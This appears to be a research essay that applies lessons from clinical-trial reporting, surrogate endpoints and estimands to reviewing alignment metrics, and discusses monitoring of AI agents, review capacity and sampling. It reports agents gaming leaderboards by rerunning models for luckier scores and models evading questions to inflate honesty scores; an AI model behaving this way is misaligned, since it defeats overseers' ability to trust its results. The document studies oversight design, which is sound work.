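| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

The numbers for Annals and the BMJ are too small to rank them. The Lancet took 150 days on average to publish a letter, and many readers had presumably lost interest by then.

Editors at Annals objected that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor, and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They're right, but CONSORT only requires researchers to disclose changes. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study at the end, and disclosed this in the paper. JAMA and the New England Journal said that they lacked space for every planned outcome, although papers in both journals included new outcomes without disclosing that they were new. The New England Journal also said that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took Goldacre's team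 between one and seven hours per trial.

One disagreement involved a hepatitis C trial that had planned to measure whether the virus was still undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. The New England Journal's editors told reporters that the paper did include this result, and pointed to a figure for week 4. But that figure was from the fourth week of a 12-week treatment, so it was evidence only of whether the drug was working so far, not of whether patients stayed well without it. The editors were experts looking for an error, and they still confused the two measures, apparently because both were about "week 4". Two definitions of deception that share a name could easily cause the same mistake.

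The Lancet published most of the letters alongside replies from the trials' authors, and Goldacre and colleagues judged that most of these replies contained further misunderstandings of what correct reporting requires. This is the critics' own account, but they published all their coding sheets and correspondence, and the feedback they received identified only two mistakes among 756 discrepancies.

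Anyone could object to a trial report, but the journal that had accepted the report decided whether to publish the objection. A laboratory would have the same conflict of interest if it let the team running a study decide which objections to the study's metric go on record.

### Showing reviewers the registered outcome

Peer reviewers could catch a changed outcome before publication by checking the trial's registry entry, but most don't. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, surveyed trial authors and journal reviewers, 676 of whom had reviewed a trial in the previous two years. Only 232 (34%) had examined the registry. Among those who hadn't, the most common reasons were that the manuscript gave no registration number (34%), they lacked time (33%) and they didn't find registered information useful (26%). Thirteen assumed the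 journal had already checked.

Of the 232 reviewers who looked, 206 said they mentioned discrepancies in their reviews. It would be surprising if nearly all of them had found one, so some may have reported what they would do if they found one, not what they had done. Only 37.5% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those who care about registration were probably more likely to reply, so the share of all reviewers who check may be below a third.

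About half of the survey respondents who thought that checking was the peer reviewer's job expected it to help if journals sent the registered details with the manuscript. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested this at 13 medical journals in a trial called PRE-REPORT. All the journals began with their usual review process, then switched, in random order over several months, to one in which each reviewer also received a data sheet. The sheet gave the submitted trial's dates of registration and enrolment and its primary outcomes as they stood when enrolment began. Researchers can edit a registry entry later, so listing these outcomes saved reviewers the work of finding the old version. The staggered design let the team compare each journal with itself as well as with the others.

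Reviewers didn't know a study was under way. Jones and colleagues explain in the protocol that the sheet included no comparison with the manuscript and no instructions, so the reviewers had to decide whether and how to use it.

| | Usual review | With data sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts submitted | 243 | 176 |
| Manuscripts published | 105 (43%) | 68 (39%) |
| Published trials whose primary outcomes matched the registry | 40 (38%) | 27 (40%) |

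The sheet made no detectable difference. After modelling, the estimated effect was a 6-point drop in matching outcomes, with a 90% confidence interval from a 27-point drop to a 15-point rise.

PRE-REPORT's definition of success partly explains its result, so the result alone doesn't show that reviewers ignore the information they're given. Under the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *The effect of providing peer reviewers with registry information* (2018), a trial that wasn't registered in advance automatically counted as a mismatch, which a reviewer can't fix. Based on figures in the conference summary, *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, 49 of the 173 published trials had registered late and 7 had not registered at all, so 56 could never have matched. Another 67 did match. That leaves 50 trials (29%) in which a reviewer might have corrected the outcome,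 and in some of those the registered outcome was probably too vague to compare with anything.

If the data sheet had led reviewers to correct half of these 50, the overall rate would have risen by about 14 points, just inside the confidence interval. PRE-REPORT is good evidence that a data sheet doesn't solve the problem, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit in the cases that reviewers could fix. It also tested only the effect of giving reviewers information. A laboratory that attaches the approved definition to every study report can't assume that anybody will compare the two.

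### Making the comparison somebody's job

*Discrepancy review* (TARG Meta-Research Group and collaborators, 2022) tested assigning a person to compare the documents, using 21 manuscripts at two journals. The first method covered 18 features of a study, from hypotheses to blinding, and took a median of 105 minutes for a clinical trial registration. A simpler version with eight guiding questions took 28 minutes. The reviewers knew research methods but weren't experts in the manuscripts' subjects.

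Twelve of the manuscripts were published. Reviewers had made 59 comments on them, of which authors fully addressed 31 and partly addressed 10. Three manuscripts accounted for most of the comments that authors ignored. There was no comparison group, so authors might have made some of these corrections anyway. Still, a specific request to the author seems more promising than a data sheet without instructions.

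The reviewers mostly agreed in their written reports about the substantial discrepancies, but they agreed much less about how important it was to address the discrepancies in a manuscript. When two people rated this importance on a three-step scale for 13 submitted manuscripts, they gave the same rating to five, and their kappa was 0.05, barely better than chance. They easily resolved the differences by talking, often because one had noticed something the other had missed.

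A program or a non-specialist could probably find changes made to an alignment metric since its approval, but two people who discuss whether a change matters may judge better than either would alone.

### Drugs that improved the wrong measure

A registry can show that researchers switched outcomes, but not that the outcome they registered was a poor one. Trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a proxy for what patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Surrogates are useful because they usually give an answer sooner and with fewer patients. *Surrogate endpoints and competing risk of death in cardiac arrest research* (McCredie and Scales, 2016) describes how early studies in that field typically use surrogates to inform the larger trials that measure survival.

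The best-known failure of a substitute measure involves irregular heartbeats. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, which can cause extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can degenerate into a chaotic rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test this. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, 1,498 heart attack survivors received flecainide, encainide or a placebo.

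The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but more of the patients taking them died. Researchers stopped using both drugs after an interim analysis in 1989 revealed this. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report with a literature review, reports that a follow-up trial of a third drug, ethmozine, also ended early because of higher mortality. The surrogate had a plausible mechanism, doctors could measure it accurately, and the drugs improved it, but it was still not a good substitute for survival.

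A smaller trial shows how a surrogate measure can look good while deaths accumulate. *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, a critique of how researchers analyse such data, describes a six-week comparison of the drug lorcainide with a placebo in 95 patients with suspected heart attacks. The main outcome was severe arrhythmia.

| | Lorcainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at the start | 48 | 47 |
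| Deaths by week 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Patients with heart recordings in week 6 | 24 | 34 |
| Severe arrhythmia among those recorded | 2 (8%) | 13 (38%) |
| Death or severe arrhythmia, among those recorded or dead | 11 of 33 (33%) | 14 of 35 (40%) |

The trial's researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent, and noted that they hadn't designed the study to measure survival. But the patients who died had no heart recordings in week 6, so the 8% figure excludes them. The last row, which isn't part of the original analysis, counts deaths as failures, which removes most of the drug's advantage. That row still leaves out 27 patients who survived but had no recording. An honesty score that excludes evasive answers has the same weakness, because training can change which answers remain in the calculation.

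*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Holman's argument that the popularity of the drugs tested in CAST was a case of massive sponsorship bias. If so, the surrogate may have owed part of its acceptance to companies that profited from it.

*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that doctors overreacted to CAST. Most CAST patients had only recently had their heart attacks, and few had received treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. Guidelines nonetheless extended the warning to related drugs and other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. If that's right, evidence for or against a measure in one setting may not apply in another.

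### Approval for a stated use

Drug regulators deal with this by accepting each surrogate only for a particular use, so a measure that is acceptable for one disease or type of drug may not be acceptable for another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a table of surrogate endpoints that lists the disease, patients and type of drug for each one. For biomarkers, the agency calls the stated use the "context of use".

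The table also sorts surrogates into two levels of trust. Some have enough evidence to support ordinary approval. Others are only reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and can support accelerated approval for serious conditions. In that case the company generally has to run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if those trials fail.

Laboratories could copy both ideas, for example by approving an honesty score only for comparing versions of a chatbot, and marking it as provisional until somebody has checked it against behaviour in a different setting. Provisional approval would need a date for the check and a named person responsible for it, or a temporary metric could easily become permanent.

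### Fixing the question before the analysis

Even a registered outcome can leave the question ambiguous. "Pain after six months" doesn't specify how to handle patients who stopped taking the drug after one month. In November 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators and companies, adopted guidance on this problem called ICH E9(R1). It requires researchers to define an estimand, the exact treatment effect they want to know, separately from how they will calculate it. *Interpreting the Estimand Framework From a Causal Inference Perspective* distinguishes the estimand from the estimator, the statistical method, and the estimate, the resulting number. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* points out that without a stated estimand, readers have to infer the question from the methods and may get it wrong.

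PRE-REPORT is a mild example. Its protocol specified a logistic model, which normally expresses an effect as an odds ratio, but the published analysis used a linear model and reported a difference in percentage points. The outcome stayed the same. With a stated estimand, readers could tell whether the researchers had changed only the calculation or also the quantity they were estimating.

An estimand has five attributes. The fifth concerns intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. Evasions fit this definition fairly well, because once the model evades a question, nobody can observe whether it would have lied. For the invented honesty example, in which the trained model evades 60 of its 100 questions, the estimand might look like this.

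| Attribute | Choice in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Population | Questions the model knows the answer to, each with pressure to answer falsely |
| Treatment conditions | The model with and without the new training |
| Variable (endpoint) | Whether the model gives a true answer |
| Population-level summary | Difference in the percentage of true answers |
| Intercurrent events | An evasion counts as not giving a true answer |

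The estimated fall is 40 points, from 60% to 20%. To exclude evasions, someone would have to change the last row, where a reviewer would see the change without having to find it in the code.

Writing out the estimand also reveals a flaw in simply dropping the evasions. Among committed answers, the share of true ones falls from 60% (60 of 100) to 50% (20 of 40), but these are different sets of questions, and an estimand compares the same cases under both conditions. The totals don't show whether honesty fell or rose on the 40 questions that the trained model still answers. It fell from 100% to 50% if the untrained model told the truth on all 40, and rose from 0% to 50% if the untrained model lied on all of them.

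A doctor usually can't solve this problem, because each patient in a trial typically receives only one of the treatments. Alignment researchers can put every question to both models and compare the answers question by question. Asking for this comparison is useful and takes a reviewer little effort.

The estimand framework isn't yet universal in medicine. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes estimands in a separate box because the experts who updated the guideline couldn't agree to include them in the guideline itself. A completed estimand table mainly makes the choice of question easier to find and dispute, and doesn't show that the choice is right.

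### What medicine can eventually observe

Approval may well work better in a laboratory than in medical publishing. Journal reviewers can only advise, and they usually see a trial after it has ended, when it is too late to collect a missing measurement. A laboratory can let its reviewers reject a metric before the experiment runs. It can also save every answer and rescore the study if somebody later objects to the metric's definition.

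But medical researchers can check a surrogate against the outcome itself, which alignment researchers often can't do. Researchers in CAST discovered that a surrogate was bad by counting deaths, and they didn't need a theory of arrhythmia to agree on the count. They could also stop the trial once the count looked bad, which limited the harm to the people enrolled. The corresponding test for a measure of deception would be to give a capable AI system real power and see whether it deceives people about something important, which researchers can't do safely.

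## How much checking is possible across many studies

Goldacre's team spent between one and seven hours comparing the documents for each clinical trial, which was manageable for 67 trials. AI agents can produce far more work to check. In Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 methods across all their runs, and the winning method for each failure was the best of roughly 150. Checking 150 methods for an hour each would take one person almost four working weeks.

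The costs differ just as much. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. A team of five agents that used its full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the hardware that trains the models. At the researchers' rate, 150 hours of human review would cost $22,500.

### Volumes inside a laboratory

Anthropic has also published figures for its wider research operation. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform for research and engineering. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed. A second system examines what agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000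 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flag rate as one to two transcripts per 1,000, which implies that the system examines 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People see roughly one in every one to two million of those transcripts through this system. That may be reasonable for the monitors' purpose of catching dangerous behaviour, but they probably wouldn't flag an agent for choosing a poor honesty metric.

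Most of the 30,000 agents may be writing ordinary software, so they can't be counted as 30,000 studies. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that safety work used about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research and development in a sample week in July. If the agents were divided in the same proportion, which is only a guess, about 3,600 would be doing safety work at any moment. Nobody has published how many of them design measurements.

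### Code review as output doubled

The best data on how reviewers respond to a rising volume of AI work come from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity with AI within a year. The company measured progress in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

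The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
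| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards. People commented on roughly 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the later 310, so they did more detailed reviewing in total, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Careful review per person seems to have been nearly fixed, and the extra work got a quick approval or no human review.

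He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, these measures miss many defects and any long-term difficulty in maintaining the code. Bug fixes also grew faster than other work, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired AI-written code. The company measured success by counting merged pull requests, which captured the gain in speed but not the loss of human review.

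Code review is only a partial guide to reviewing operational definitions. Bad code often fails a test or causes problems for customers, but a bad rubric can keep producing plausible scores for years, so a laboratory could stop reading its definitions and see no change in any number it tracks. However, a study contains far fewer definitions than a software project contains code changes, and many studies can use the same definition. The drift towards approval without comment seems the finding most likely to apply to definitions as well, because it depends on how much time reviewers have rather than what they are reviewing.

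### Counting the errors that get through

To know whether its reviewers are keeping up, a company would have to count the errors they miss. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this through "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". The company would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, it would record whether and how a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped with the review, and what defects were found. It would also record how severe each defect was and whether it was found during review, before use or after use.

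Chan and colleagues give no data for this proposal, and they expect it to take more effort than any of the other oversight measures they recommend to companies. They point out that defects are fairly easy to define in code, whereas reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and it may be discovered long after publication. A flawed definition of deception is more like a defect in a paper than a defect in code.

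Comparing levels of review could also mislead. A company will probably give its most difficult work the closest review, and close review finds more defects, so the most closely reviewed work could look the worst. To avoid this, the company could give a random sample from every level the same thorough second review and count the defects that the ordinary review missed.

Two independent reviews also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed. Suppose two people check the same 100 definitions. The first finds 12 flawed ones and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one found, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about half of all flaws. The total would then be about 20. Together they found 16, so they would have missed about 4. This estimate assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes, and it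 leaves out any kind of flaw that neither of them can recognise.

### Checking methods or checking measurements

Reviewing all 1,601 methods in Anthropic's study would take 1,601 hours, or 40 weeks of full-time work, assuming one hour per method. Checking the benchmarks would take much less time. The ten failures had 40 to 60 benchmarks between them, including the held-out ones, and the researchers inspected about 50 items from each. Assuming two minutes per item, one benchmark would take 100 minutes and all of them would take 67 to 100 hours.

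That is 4–6% of the time needed to review every method. Long conversations would take more than two minutes to read, but even at ten minutes an item, the benchmarks would take 333 to 500 hours.

The saving depends on many methods sharing a few suites of benchmarks. If each study proposed its own suite of four to six benchmarks, the same inspection would take 7 to 10 hours per study, or 667 to 1,000 hours for 100 studies. One full-time reviewer could then approve only four to six studies a week. The human work grows with the number of different definitions, not the number of experiments. A laboratory can limit the number of definitions by requiring agents to use an approved one unless they can explain why none fits.

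### What a sample can rule out

Inspecting 50 items per benchmark leaves most of the material unread, but probability theory gives a limit on what a random sample is likely to miss. If a share *r* of the examples is flawed, the chance that *n* random examples include no flawed ones is

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the flaw rate after a sample with no flaws:

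*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a reader finds no errors in the 25 raw examples in Anthropic's admission check, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 11%. Lowering it to 2% would require reading 149 examples without finding an error, which takes about five hours at two minutes each.

| Share of examples that are flawed | Chance that 25 examples include a flawed one | Chance that 149 examples include a flawed one |
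|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 95% |
| 5% | 72% | More than 99% |
| 10% | 93% | More than 99% |

Small benchmarks need somewhat smaller samples. The benchmarks in Anthropic's study averaged about 200 test examples, and in a set of exactly 200, a sample of 105 with no flaws is enough to rule out a flaw rate of 2% or more. A reviewer could also read all 200 in under seven hours. If an agent writes new scenarios for every run, there is no fixed set to read in full, so the reviewer needs the larger sample of 149.

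These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every flaw they read. If they recognise only 30%, as in the pessimistic version of the earlier invented example, finding nothing wrong in 25 examples is consistent with a flaw rate as high as 38%. Lowering that bound to 2% would take about 500 examples.

Checking more examples against a definition doesn't help if the definition measures the wrong thing. In the invented honesty study, a reviewer could read 149 evasions and find that the judge model had correctly marked every one as a success under the agent's rubric. A single evasion would reveal the problem if the reviewer compared it with the study's original question. Comparing a few varied examples with that question may be more useful than checking another hundred against the rubric.

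### One metric for a hundred studies

Sharing definitions saves time but changes how errors are distributed. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 studies, and each metric has a 5% chance of a flaw that invalidates the studies using it. The table compares three arrangements, assuming flaws occur independently.

| | 100 separate metrics | 10 metrics, each used by 10 studies | One shared metric |
|---|---|---|---|
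| Expected number of affected studies | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that no study is affected | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| Chance that more than 10 are affected | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 are affected | Practically zero | Practically zero | 5% |

All three arrangements have the same expected number of affected studies. If each study informs a separate small decision, the laboratory might not care which arrangement it uses. But if a developer combines all 100 studies to decide whether one model is safe, a 5% chance of losing all the evidence at once seems much worse than five scattered errors. The scattered errors may change little, while a shared error could reverse the conclusion.

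If 100 studies share one metric, reviewers can check it more thoroughly. With 200 hours available, they could spend all 200 on the shared metric instead of two hours on each of 100 separate ones. If the longer review reduced the chance of a flaw from 5% to 1%, the expected number of affected studies would fall from five to one. A shared flaw is also easier to come across because it appears in every study. If only five of the 100 studies were flawed, someone who opened 10 at random would have a 42% chance of including at least one of them. But the reader may not recognise a shared flaw, and someone who misses it in one study may well miss it in the next nine.

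Separate metrics may provide less protection than they appear to in the table. If copies of the same agent wrote all 100 metrics, the errors in them are probably correlated, and the laboratory could have to review all 100 while still facing much of the risk of relying on one.

A sensible compromise is to review one main metric thoroughly and have someone else write a second metric without seeing the first. The laboratory could use the second metric to rescore saved answers from some of the studies, and a person could look at the cases where the two disagree. If each metric has an independent 5% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%, though it would be higher if they share assumptions.

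### Where to spend the hours

Approving a definition once and keeping it under version control, so that software can flag any later change, takes the least work per study. But an unchanged benchmark can stop being a good measure when the tested model changes. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark with a particular model only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. A score near zero might mean the model couldn't do the task, and a score near the top would leave little room for improvement. They also note that benchmarks need new curation as models become more capable. Version control wouldn't detect that need, or the use of an approved score for a new purpose.

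Random sampling of finished studies includes work nobody had thought to worry about. It can show how common recognisable flaws are, but it is poor at finding rare ones. Suppose Anthropic's staff read 149 transcripts in a week, chosen at random from those the monitoring system hadn't flagged, and found nothing wrong. The 2% bound would still allow for one to two million problem transcripts among the 50 to 100 million.

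Reviewing by stakes means that people check the work where a mistake would matter most. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest listing the actions that AI systems may take with each level of human approval, including none. For definitions, such a list might let an agent correct a typo or add test cases of an approved type on its own, but not change how the rubric treats evasions.

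A study that seemed minor at first can escape this kind of review and later support a decision to release a model. A laboratory could match the level of review to the decision a study supports, and require a new review when the study is put to a more serious use. It should also count how many other studies depend on a definition, since a rubric used in fifty minor studies is important. A person, not an agent, should decide which studies are important enough to read, because that is also a judgement.

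AI pre-screening can cover every study, and some evidence suggests that it helps. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, with help from 45 expert scientists. It reports that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. A first AI reviewer therefore adds a good deal to a human panel, and a second probably adds less. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms. An AI screen might similarly direct a person to the right part of a rubric without identifying what is wrong with it.

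People who have received AI reviews describe similar limits. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey from a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26, in which 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't. About half (49.4%) agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. The Decoder relays an analysis in which Anthropic looked back at bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and found that automated code review would have spotted roughly one in three. Those bugs had already got past the existing checks, so catching a third is a real benefit, but about two-thirds would still have got through. None of these results concerns the choice of a metric.

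Checking studies one at a time can also miss problems that only appear across several. Of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged for cheating, 26 involved rerunning the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Each run could look legitimate by itself. They caught these cases by having a monitor read the agents' full records afterwards, including their reasoning. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was one of these reruns.

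The four approaches miss different things, so a laboratory would probably combine them. The hypothetical plan below assumes a laboratory has 100 studies and 200 hours of reviewers' time each month.

| Use of reviewers' time | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of shared definitions | 3 definitions at 20 hours | 60 |
| Studies that could affect a model's release | 5 studies at 14 hours | 70 |
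| Random choice from the other 95 studies | 10 studies at 4 hours | 40 |
| Changes and possible flaws found by software or AI | 30 studies at 1 hour | 30 |

A person would look individually at no more than 45 of the 100 studies. If five of the 95 less important studies had a flaw that a reader would recognise, the random sample would include at least one of them 43% of the time. Over three months at the same rate, that chance rises to 82%, so sampling would probably reveal a recurring flaw, though perhaps only after other people had used the results. The laboratory should label the remaining 55 studies as unread, so that nobody later cites them as checked by a person.
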